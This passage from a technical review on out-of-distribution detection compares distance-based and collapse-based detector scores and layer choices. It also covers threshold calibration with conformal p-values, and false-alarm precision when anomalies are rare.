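For a fine-tuned image classifier with plenty of labelled training data, Mahalanobis++ is the sensible default. The relative version performs almost as well on NINCO but worse on textures, as expected from a score that cancels shared directions. With scaled features from the SwinV2, it accepted 37% of the texture images, compared with 29% for Mahalanobis++. The relative version makes more sense for a general-purpose network without fine-tuning, or when the likely anomalies are new classes that resemble the old ones.

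ViM is a good choice when the anomalies are likely to look unlike anything in the training data. It needs a classifier's weights and biases, but no labels for the training images. It matched or slightly beat Mahalanobis++ on several DeiT and EVA networks, but was 8 to 15 percentage points behind on many other networks.

The averages understate how useful the nearest-neighbour score is. It needs neither class labels nor a covariance matrix, so it can still be used when the training data have no classes, when a class consists of several separate groups, or when there are too few examples to estimate a covariance. The differences between scores can also nearly disappear on small networks. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein measured an FPR of 74.4% with nearest neighbours and 74.5% with Mahalanobis++. Both figures are poor, and changing the score cannot help much if the network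 gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that no family of scores is best in every setting. In convolutional networks (the type that includes ResNets), scores based on the margin between classes did best on near OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less familiar. In fine-tuned vision transformers, scores based on residuals usually did best. They then tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network from eight measurements of how far its features had collapsed, without using any OOD images from that network. After learning from VGG-13 networks, the method produced shortlists of scores for ResNet-18 networks. The performance gap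 between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55 to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice.

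## Choosing the layer, and whether tighter clusters help

Most of the detectors described so far use the penultimate layer, but the same scores can be computed from any layer, or from several together. The choice matters because early layers of an image network respond to edges, colours and textures, while the penultimate layer mainly retains what separates the training classes. A blurred photograph may therefore look unusual in the early layers and ordinary in the penultimate one. An animal from a species missing from the training data may show the opposite pattern, since its fur and outline are familiar and only their combination is new.

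### A single layer

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored images at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They used the energy score

$$E_\ell(x) = -\ln\sum_i e^{h_{\ell,i}},$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is the $i$-th number in layer $\ell$'s representation. At the output layer, these numbers are the class scores, and the energy is the same quantity that ViM adds to its residual. Guglielmo and Masana then used the correct answers to pick the hidden layer with the best AUROC.

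| Unfamiliar images | AUROC at the output layer | AUROC at the best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Near OOD (average) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Far OOD (average) | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered brightness | 0.57 | 0.83 |

These figures are an upper limit on what choosing one hidden layer could achieve. In some layers the unfamiliar images had lower energy than the normal ones, so deciding which end of the scale counted as unusual also required the correct answers, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The best layer also varied. Early layers did well on corrupted images, and later ones tended to do better on new classes. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) similarly found that no single layer was best for all anomalies in medical imaging.

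Even with the correct answers, a hidden layer was not always better than the output layer. For a vision transformer with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the best hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.79 on near OOD images, compared with 0.91 for the output layer.

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of image network, with ImageNet as the normal data, and found that the last layer was usually the best single layer. This seems to contradict Guglielmo and Masana, but the two studies evaluated the layers differently. Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each intermediate representation through the network's own final step and measured the confidence of the resulting prediction. That step was trained only on last-layer features, so it may work poorly on an earlier layer even if that layer contains useful information. Distance scores avoid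 this problem because their means and covariance are estimated separately at each layer.

### Several layers together

If different anomalies show up in different layers, it makes sense to use more than one. Meza De la Jara and colleagues did this with CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing its representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, and the highest probability is the confidence score. A low score indicates an unusual image. The method averages this score over a set of layers that always includes the last one.

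The method chooses the set without OOD examples. For each candidate set, it computes the averaged confidence of a sample of normal images, sorts the values into a histogram, and measures the histogram's entropy, $H=-\sum_b p_b\ln p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$. It picks the set with the lowest entropy, since a low entropy means that normal images get similar scores. This is a reasonable guide, but it can fail, because a score that was the same for every image would have an entropy of zero and couldn't distinguish OOD images from normal ones.

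The gains were large in the smaller CLIP models. The share of OOD images accepted as normal, averaged over four datasets, fell from 42.3% to 30.7% in ViT-B/16 and from 45.6% to 29.0% in ViT-B/32. On two near-OOD datasets, the average fell from 85.1% to 74.8%, which is still poor. With ViT-B/16, the share of texture images accepted fell from 57% to 26%, but the share of images accepted from SUN, a collection of scene photographs, rose from 37% to 46%. In the larger ViT-L/14, the average barely changed, from 37.2% to 37.1%.

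Sets of three to six layers worked best, but which sets worked well depended on the normal dataset. Randomly chosen sets did about as well on average as those picked by entropy, though their results varied much more. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging several layers, and the entropy rule may mainly protect against an unlucky choice. Reading the additional layers added only about 3% to the processing time in ViT-B/16.

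Another approach combines the features before scoring them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, blend representations from several layers of a pre-trained transformer, giving each layer a calculated weight, and compute the Mahalanobis distance in the blended space. They report better detection than methods based on the penultimate layer, both with and without fine-tuning. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, joined 128 numbers from an early stage of a ResNet-18 to 512 from the last stage. On CIFAR-10, this raised the average AUROC from 0.927 to 0.937. The AUROC rose from 0.899 to 0.916 for house numbers but stayed at about 0.896 for new object classes from CIFAR-100. However, each of these AUROCs comes from a single training run, and repeated runs of the two-layer version varied by about as much as the average gain.

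Combining layers poorly can make detection worse than using a single layer. Guglielmo and Masana collected the energies of all layers into one list per image and scored the lists by Mahalanobis distance, by nearest neighbours and by how well a small network could reconstruct them. Nearest neighbours did best of the three, with average AUROCs of 0.85 on near OOD and 0.89 on far OOD images, but the output layer alone had 0.88 and 0.91.

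#### How to add scores from different layers

Layers are difficult to compare partly because their scores are on different scales, since the squared Mahalanobis distance grows with the number of features. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance for normal inputs averages 512 in a layer with 512 features (standard deviation 32) and 128 in a layer with 128 features (standard deviation 16).

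Suppose an input scores 176 in the small layer, three standard deviations above average, and 512 in the large one, which is average. If the two scores vary independently, their sum has an average of 640 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16^2+32^2}\approx36$. The input's total of 688 is only 1.3 standard deviations above average, because the large layer's random variation hides the deviation in the small one. Standardising each score first works better: subtract its average on normal inputs and divide by its standard deviation. The detector can then average the standardised scores or use the largest.

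The table shows the share of normal inputs that would raise a false alarm if the threshold were just low enough to catch the anomaly. These figures assume the scores roughly follow a bell curve.

| Anomaly | Raw sum | Average of standardised scores | Largest standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations in the small layer only | 9% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Two standard deviations in both layers | 0.4% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

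Taking the largest score across layers works better for anomalies that appear in one layer, and averaging the scores works better for those that show up more weakly in several. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces the benefit of averaging.

### Detectors that use neural collapse

The last hidden layer is also where neural collapse, the tendency of training data to form tight, evenly spaced clusters, is strongest. Inputs outside these clusters seem like they should be easy to detect, and several detectors rely on this geometry directly.

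Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, propose a fifth tendency in addition to the four that Papyan and colleagues described. As training continues, the average representation of OOD data becomes perpendicular to every class mean:

$$\frac{\mu_c\cdot\mu^{\text{OOD}}}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu^{\text{OOD}}\|}\to 0 .$$

They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured these angles at intervals during training, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN images as OOD data. The angles approached 90 degrees as training progressed. This tendency applies to the average of a whole OOD dataset, so individual images may still point towards a class.

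Their detector, also called NECO, measures how much of a representation lies in a principal space like ViM's. With $P$ for the projection onto that space, the score is

$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|Ph\|}{\|h\|},$$

and low values are unusual. A representation of length 5, with a component of length 4 inside the principal space and one of length 3 outside it, scores 0.8. By Pythagoras's theorem, $\text{NECO}^2 = 1-\|r\|^2/\|h\|^2$, where $r$ is the part outside. NECO therefore ranks inputs by a quantity much like ViM's residual, but divided by the full length of the vector. This makes it insensitive to length, so an unfamiliar image cannot pass just because it produces weak activity. Ben Ammar and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and for vision transformers on ImageNet.

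Liu and Qin's detector uses the alignment between class means and the classifier's weights (NC3). It shifts the origin to the mean of all training features and measures the angle between an input's representation and the weight vector of the predicted class, which should be small for a normal input. The detector also uses the length of the representation, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to the origin.

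The variance of distances that *MahaVar* adds to the Mahalanobis score also relies on this geometry. A simple version of the argument uses ordinary distances. Suppose all class means are 10 units apart and every normal input lies within 1 unit of its own mean. Its distance to each other mean is then at least 9. With ten classes, the variance of the ten distances is at least

$$\frac{C-1}{C^2}(9-1)^2=\frac{9}{100}\times 64=5.76 .$$

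An input equally far from all ten means has a variance of zero, whatever the distance. With 1,000 classes, the same formula gives only 0.064, because one small distance hardly affects the variance of a thousand distances. Classifiers with many classes can also have too few features to space their means equally. A thousand equally spaced means need 999 dimensions, but the ViT-B transformer has only 768 features. *MahaVar* attributes the weaker separation in ViT-B to this limit, though its detector still had the best average results on ImageNet across three networks.

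These results show that the geometry of collapse contains useful information, but not that more collapse would be better. None of the detector comparisons varies the degree of collapse while keeping everything else fixed. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) came closer to such a test, finding that scaling features to unit length during training brought on collapse early and improved OOD detection. But scaling also removes variation in feature length, which can improve a distance score by itself, so the collapse may not have caused the improvement.

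### When tighter clusters hide unfamiliar inputs

Ray tested tightness more directly by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each representation and the centre of its class. The penalty tripled Ray's measure of cluster compactness, from 2.5 to 7.5, and slightly raised the classifier's accuracy, from 93.1% to 93.4%. But detection got worse on all three OOD datasets, and the average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937.

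The evidence is fairly weak. Ray trained the version without CenterLoss only once. Five runs with CenterLoss had average AUROCs from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so the difference of 0.012 is not much larger than the variation between runs. The final score also came from a small network trained on house numbers and random noise as examples of OOD images, and CenterLoss could have affected that network's training as well as the distances. The experiment suggests that tightening the clusters does not reliably help, but it is too small to show that tightening them hurts.

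*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason for concern. It studies classifiers trained on a single domain, where all the classes share the same visual setting, such as tissue samples under a microscope or satellite photographs. If every training image looks like a microscope slide, that look does not help distinguish the classes. Training therefore gives the network no reason to preserve features that respond to it, and regularisation, which favours simpler solutions, tends to remove them. A photograph of a street may then produce features that differ little from those of a tissue sample.

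They call this domain-sensitivity collapse and measure it with the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the features use. If $p_j$ is the share of the total variance in direction $j$, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j)$. Four directions with equal shares give 4, and one dominant direction gives a value near 1. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, which have 2,048 features, on eight single-domain datasets. In six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, so the features held little more than was needed to tell the classes apart. The two exceptions were photographs of rocks and of rubbish, whose classes are visually varied. The effective rank was about 62 times the number of classes for rocks and 13 times for rubbish.

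A Mahalanobis detector may not solve this problem, even though dividing by a small variance magnifies small deviations. A nearly collapsed covariance matrix needs shrinkage or a similar correction before it can be inverted, and the correction limits that magnification. If it adds $\gamma$ to every variance, the part of the representation outside the class directions, $r$, can contribute at most $\|r\|^2/\gamma$ to the score. With $\|r\|^2=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, that is at most 0.1, while normal scores can reach the hundreds.

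Yang and colleagues restored some of the lost directions by using DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, as a teacher. They took DINOv2's representation of each training image, removed the directions that separate the classes, and trained the new network to predict what remained as well as the label. The teacher is not needed after training. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 comparisons, for example from 8.1 to 15.9 on satellite images. Averaged over the eight datasets, the share of images from other domains accepted as normal fell by 11.6 percentage points for the Mahalanobis score, 10.8 for ViM and 12.9 for nearest neighbours.

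A detector using DINOv2's own features accepted only 1.1% of images from other domains but 81.2% of images from withheld classes in the same domain. A general-purpose network can tell a street from a tissue sample but may not distinguish two kinds of tissue, so it can complement a specialised classifier but not replace it.

### Why the results differ

Collapse reduces both the spread of normal inputs and their distance from unfamiliar ones. Detection depends on the ratio of distance to spread. Suppose that, in some direction, normal and unfamiliar inputs are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, and their means are 4 apart. The AUROC in that direction is 0.92. If further training reduces both standard deviations to 0.5 and the distance to 2, the AUROC rises to 0.998. If it reduces the distance to 0.4 instead, the AUROC falls to 0.71, even though the normal cluster is just as tight.

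This could reconcile NECO with the single-domain results. CIFAR-10 contains airplanes against the sky, ships on water and animals on grass, so the features that separate its classes also respond to differences in setting. A network trained on tissue samples has no such features. Yang and colleagues still found that OOD images had more of their representation outside the class directions than normal images did in 28 of 30 comparisons on the six collapsed datasets. NECO relies on this kind of difference, but it is apparently too small here for the standard scores to use. A score based on proportions, such as NECO, might detect more of it if the normal images' share outside the class directions is even smaller.

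Near OOD inputs pose a different problem because their differences from the training data may lie within the class directions. In Li and colleagues' work, for example, the representations of dog images fell among those of cat images. Tightening the cat cluster would help only if it did not also pull the dogs toward the cat mean.

Collapse also carries over only partly to new images. If the variance in some direction is 0.01 for training images but 0.04 for new normal images, that direction contributes, on average, four times as much as it should to the new images' squared Mahalanobis distance. A higher threshold would correct this if the factor were the same in every direction, but it can differ, and then ordinary images may rank as more anomalous than unfamiliar ones. Prolonged training can make this worse without any sign in the training data.

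### Drifting towards a constant

Unfamiliar inputs can thus land inside a class cluster, between clusters, or outside the directions that the classes use. They also tend to have short representation vectors, which affects the network's predictions. *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. The paper reports this on eight datasets, with convolutional networks and transformers.

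The last layer gives class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot h+b_c$. As $h$ shrinks towards zero, the scores approach the biases $b_c$, which are the same for every input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, the best constant guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. For a network trained to predict a quantity by minimising squared error, it is the average of the training values.

As inputs become stranger, the prediction drifts towards 10% for each class if there are ten equally common classes, and the low confidence is a warning. The prediction can be misleading when classes are unbalanced. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, the prediction for an increasingly strange scan would drift towards "95% healthy", which looks like a confident diagnosis. A detector that uses the length of the representation vector can still detect that it is unusually short. Detectors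 that scale every vector to unit length, as Müller and Hein recommend, lose that signal but get more reliable distances.

The drift has exceptions. A network built only from linear steps and functions that set negative numbers to zero is linear along any straight line once it is far enough from the origin, so as an image's pixel values are scaled up, the class scores eventually grow in proportion and the confidence usually approaches 100%. The drift is also a weak guide to near OOD inputs, which can activate familiar features strongly.

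### Predicting detector quality from normal data

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the normal data that predict whether a network's features suit a distance-based detector. They studied many image models, all with ImageNet as the normal data. The best summary they found is the product of two numbers.

The first is the local intrinsic dimension, $m$, which estimates how many directions the data vary in around a typical point. Let $r_j$ be the distance from a representation to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate at that point is

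$$m=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1},$$

with $k=50$, and Janiak and colleagues average it over the dataset. The formula works because the number of neighbours within a radius grows as the radius to the power $m$. Halving the radius leaves half of the neighbours on a line, a quarter on a surface, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. When the dimension is high, nearly all the neighbours are therefore at almost the same distance, the logarithms are close to zero, and the estimate is large.

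The other number is the slope of the within-class spectrum. To compute it, we sort the within-class variances from largest to smallest, $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, and fit a straight line to their logarithms, $\ln\lambda_j\approx a+s\,j$. A slope of $-0.01$ means that each variance is about 1% smaller than the one before, so the variance falls by a factor of about 1,100 over 700 directions.

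Models with a lower product $m|s|$ had better detectors. In a presentation of the work, Janiak and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude between the product and the false positive rate. Multiplying all features by a constant leaves both $m$ and $s$ unchanged, so the product reflects the shape of the clusters rather than their size. For a given local dimension, the better models have classes that spread more evenly over the available directions, which fits the finding that features confined to a few directions make poor detectors.

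A steep spectrum causes trouble because it makes the score depend heavily on the direction of a displacement. In the two-class example above, the same displacement counts 16 times as much along the second axis as along the first. This would be harmless if the clusters were perfectly Gaussian, since normal inputs would rarely stray that far along the narrow axis. But real features do not follow the model exactly, and dividing by very small variances magnifies their deviations from it. Normal inputs then get widely varying scores, and the threshold has to be high to accept 95% of them.

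The same product guides the choice of $\beta$ in radial scaling, which divides each feature vector by its length to the power $\beta$. The procedure computes $m|s|$ for values of $\beta$ from $-2$ to $2$ and picks the interior value where the product differs most from the average of its values at the two endpoints. This is usually a peak but sometimes a trough.

| Average FPR at 95%, 12 models and five OOD datasets | No scaling ($\beta=0$) | Unit length ($\beta=1$) | Chosen $\beta$ |
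|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |

The gains are small. For the ordinary Mahalanobis score, most of the gain over unit length comes from near OOD images, where the rate falls from 59.0% to 57.8%. The choice of network affects the rate far more. With the chosen $\beta$, the same score had a rate of 45.5% on a standard vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, and 25.3% on a larger one with broader pre-training.

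Across models, a lower product goes with better detection, but within one model the procedure usually picks the $\beta$ with the highest product. Janiak and colleagues point out that a pattern across models need not hold within a single model. This is a reason for caution about using the product to compare layers, which they did not test. Two layers of one network also differ in how many features they have and in what they respond to, and neither number measures what they respond to.

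### Choosing a layer without OOD examples

The studies' results support a reasonable procedure for an image classifier with labelled training data, although none of the studies provides a complete one. Language models need separate treatment because their layers organise inputs differently.

1. Set aside normal inputs that the network did not see in training. Use one part to choose layers and keep another for the threshold. Training inputs are unsuitable for either purpose, since their clusters may be tighter than those of new data.
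2. Start with the last hidden layer and add three to five earlier layers, spaced evenly through the network. At each one, average the features over all positions in the image, scale the result to unit length, and fit the class means and a covariance matrix with shrinkage.
3. Compute the effective rank at the last hidden layer. If it is close to the number of classes, the layer has probably lost information about the visual setting. In that case, keep at least one earlier layer, or add a general-purpose network that has not been fine-tuned. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single domain gradually reduced its effective rank too.
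4. Make substitutes for unfamiliar inputs out of normal ones. Blurred, noisy and darkened copies test for changes in image quality. To test for new classes, retrain the network without a few of its classes and use those as the unfamiliar inputs. Simply leaving their means out of the detector is too easy a test, because the network has already learned features for them.
5. Measure each layer's false positive rate on every kind of substitute. Keep the last hidden layer, and add another only if it clearly improves the result on at least one kind without making the others much worse. Sets of more than about six layers are unlikely to help.
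6. Standardise the scores of the chosen layers on the normal inputs set aside for this purpose. Use their average if the substitutes stand out moderately in several layers, and the largest score if each kind stands out in only one.
7. Fix the layers and the rule for combining them before testing on any real OOD data. Otherwise the test results will be too optimistic, like those for Guglielmo and Masana's best hidden layer.

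If retraining takes too much compute and the likely anomalies are hard to imitate, the last hidden layer is the safest single choice for detecting new classes. To detect changes in image quality, the detector should also read an early layer.

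## Setting the alarm threshold and handling what is flagged

A detector's threshold usually has to be set from normal data alone, because few unusual inputs are available before deployment and later ones may look different. Normal data can be used to set the false-alarm rate (the share of normal inputs flagged), but not to estimate how many unusual inputs will be missed. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report in *ASAT* that thresholds set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted between 32% and 91% of out-of-distribution images in the OpenOOD benchmark.

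### Calibrating on held-out data

The basic method is to score a set of normal inputs, called the calibration set, and choose a threshold that the desired share of them exceeds. The calibration set must exclude data used to train the network or to fit the detector's means and covariance, because those inputs look more normal than new ones.

A threshold set on the examples used to fit the detector can flag far too many new normal inputs, even when the features are perfectly Gaussian and the class means are known. Suppose a detector estimates the covariance of 512 features from 5,000 examples. The squared Mahalanobis distances of those examples average exactly 512, because the estimate was fitted to their random variation. For new normal inputs, the average is $512\times5{,}000/(5{,}000-513)\approx571$. A threshold that flags 5% of the fitting examples lies at about 563, so it would flag more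 than half of the new normal inputs. With 50,000 examples this gap nearly disappears, but the network's training inputs still cluster more tightly than new inputs.

### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way of calibrating any score with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. With calibration scores $S_1,\dots,S_n$, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

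$$p(x)=\frac{1+|\{i: S_i\ge S(x)\}|}{n+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new input's score, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The detector raises an alarm when $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate.

The guarantee holds because, if the new input is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. The chance of a p-value of $\alpha$ or less is therefore at most $\alpha$. The features need not be Gaussian, and even a useless score would have the promised false-alarm rate, though it would catch almost nothing.

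With $n$ calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, which an input gets when it scores higher than all of them. A detector set to a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration examples to raise any alarms.

Even 9,999 examples may not be enough, because the guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 999 examples and a target of 5%, the true rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 9,999 examples and a target of one in 10,000, the threshold is the single highest score in the set. The true rate then has a $(1-\alpha)^n$, or 37%, chance of exceeding the target and a 14% chance of being more than double it. Reducing the 37% to 10% takes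 about 23,000 examples.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this variation on the SVHN house-number images. They drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images each and set a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The resulting rates closely matched the predicted Beta distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

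An operator who has only one calibration set can use a correction from Bates and colleagues that raises the p-values enough to make them valid for most individual sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. When Novello and colleagues applied such a correction to OpenOOD results at 99% confidence, it lowered most AUROCs by 1 to 2 percentage points. This drop is small, but it matters when papers compare detectors that differ by less than a point.

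### Why most alarms can be false

Unusual inputs may be so rare that a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are unusual, and that the detector performs as well as the best one on NINCO in Müller and Hein's study, catching 82% of unusual inputs while accepting 95% of normal ones. It catches 82 unusual inputs but also flags 5% of the 999,900 normal ones, or 49,995, so only about 0.16% of its alarms are correct.

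In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unusual, and the detector flags a share $T$ of the unusual inputs and a share $F$ of the normal ones, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

Raising the threshold lowers both $F$ and $T$. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the scores for normal and unusual inputs follow bell curves of the same width.

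| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Unusual inputs caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 82 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 59 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 30 | 2.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 12 | 11% |

All four rows describe the same score, with an AUROC of about 0.96. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap between AUROC and precision, the share of alarms that are correct, in detectors for language model agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, would raise 12 false alarms for every correct one if 2% of cases were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. Precision also depended on which harmless cases the test included. With attacks at 2%, it was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were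 all chosen to look suspicious.

Test sets often make alarms look more reliable than they would be in use, because they contain too many anomalies. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs were failures, and at least 97% of the alarms were correct. At a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate, the same detection rates would mean that 25% of alarms were correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

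An operator who can wait and judge many inputs together can limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ inputs, where $q$ is the tolerated share. Bates and colleagues proved that this works with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same calibration set. But flagging 82 of a million inputs with $q=10\%$ requires p-values of 0.0000082 or less, which takes about 122,000 calibration examples. The procedure will also flag few inputs or none if many normal inputs score as high as the unusual ones.

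### Adding a second check

A second check on the flagged inputs can remove false alarms while missing fewer anomalies than raising the threshold would. Suppose the check clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the correct ones. That leaves about 2,500 false alarms and 74 correct ones, a precision of 2.9%. Raising the first detector's threshold gave the same precision but caught only 30 anomalies.

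This calculation assumes that the second check is as accurate on flagged inputs as on others. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two checks built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and in the extreme case the second adds nothing. A nearest-neighbour score is therefore probably a poor second check on a Mahalanobis score from the same layer, since both will rate an ordinary photograph with odd features as unusual.

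*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) contrasts this arrangement, which flags an input only if both checks flag it, with one that runs the second check on inputs the first check accepts and flags an input if either check does. In the example, the second arrangement would catch about 16 of the 18 missed inputs, but it would need 950,000 extra checks and add about 47,500 false alarms.

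A compromise is to use two thresholds and send only the cases between them to the slower check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and a separate language model prompted to judge the unclear cases. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a similar combination sometimes outperformed either part alone, even when the second model was weaker than the probe.

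A cheap first stage saves money, but later stages can't recover any anomalies it filters out. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studied the detection of attacks on websites with a fast model called Jev, which would cost about \$93,000 a year to run on ten million requests a day. Jev alone flagged 98% of a set of recent attacks. When a simple rule set ran first and passed on only the most suspicious 20% of traffic, the combination flagged 73%. It flagged only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules scored most of these zero, the same as most harmless requests, and so did not pass them to Jev.

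### Judging a batch

Some changes can be detected only by examining many inputs together. Suppose a feature's average rises by 0.2 standard deviations. A one-sided threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs would flag about 7% of the shifted ones, so a single alarm is weak evidence of the change. But the average over 1,000 inputs normally varies by only $1/\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx0.03$ standard deviations, so a rise of 0.2 is more than six times the usual variation. A batch can also reveal a change in the mix of inputs. If a camera that used to photograph ten kinds of animal now photographs only cats, each photograph is normal on its own, but the proportion of cats in the batch is unusual.

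A two-sample test compares a batch of new inputs with a reference sample of normal ones and asks whether both could have come from the same source. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, first reduce each image to a short list of numbers. For each number, they then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions:

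$$Z=\sup_z |F_{\text{ref}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)|.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the fraction of a sample's values that are at most $z$. Testing $K$ numbers gives $K$ chances of a false alarm, so the test reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$. With ten numbers and $\alpha=5\%$, that limit is 0.5%.

Rabanser and colleagues altered images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and recorded how often the test detected the change. They compared several ways of reducing the images for the test, including the features of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The class probabilities from an ordinary classifier worked best overall.

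| Share of images altered | Batch of 10 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Removing some or all of the images of one class, which leaves the remaining images unaltered, was hard to detect. The test detected this shift 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

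Batch tests are therefore suited to changes that affect many inputs. If 100 inputs in a million are unusual, a typical batch of 1,000 contains none of them, so finding them requires scoring each input individually. A positive batch test also does not identify which inputs are unusual.

Detecting a change also doesn't show that the change matters. One test correctly detected that objects had been photographed from different angles, but the classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old. Another detected a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, where the sixes slant slightly differently, but this difference was also harmless. To assess harm, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, ask people to label the inputs it most confidently classifies as new, and check the original classifier's accuracy on those.

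Standard formulas for combining the conformal p-values of a batch can raise too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues showed that with three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. The p-values all depend on the same calibration scores, so if those happen to be low, the whole batch looks unusual at once. Two-sample tests allow for chance variation in the reference sample as well as in the batch.

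### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain, giving no answer. This needs no staff, but in the example it leaves 49,995 ordinary inputs unanswered. The false-alarm rate may also be 5% overall but much higher for some users, such as people writing in Swahili to a system calibrated mostly on English. If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, a distance score alone is a poor basis for abstaining, because the network makes mistakes on familiar inputs too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting those mistakes.

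Sending alarms to a person preserves more of the service but takes time. Reviewing 50,000 alarms at two minutes each takes about 1,670 hours and finds 82 unusual inputs. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that frequent false alarms also cause alert fatigue and erode trust in the system, so reviewers may miss the few alarms that matter. This burden can be hard to see from rates per input. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 on readings taken every ten seconds amounts to a false alarm about every three hours.

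Only about one alarm in 611 is correct, so reviewing them all is worthwhile only if the harm avoided by catching one anomaly outweighs the effort of about 611 reviews. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example that calling a customer back before a large money transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. It also suggests checking only at such high-value points, where anomalies may be more common. If 10,000 of the million inputs request a transfer, and these include 50 of the 100 unusual inputs, the same detector raises about 540 alarms on those requests. About 7.6% of those alarms are correct.

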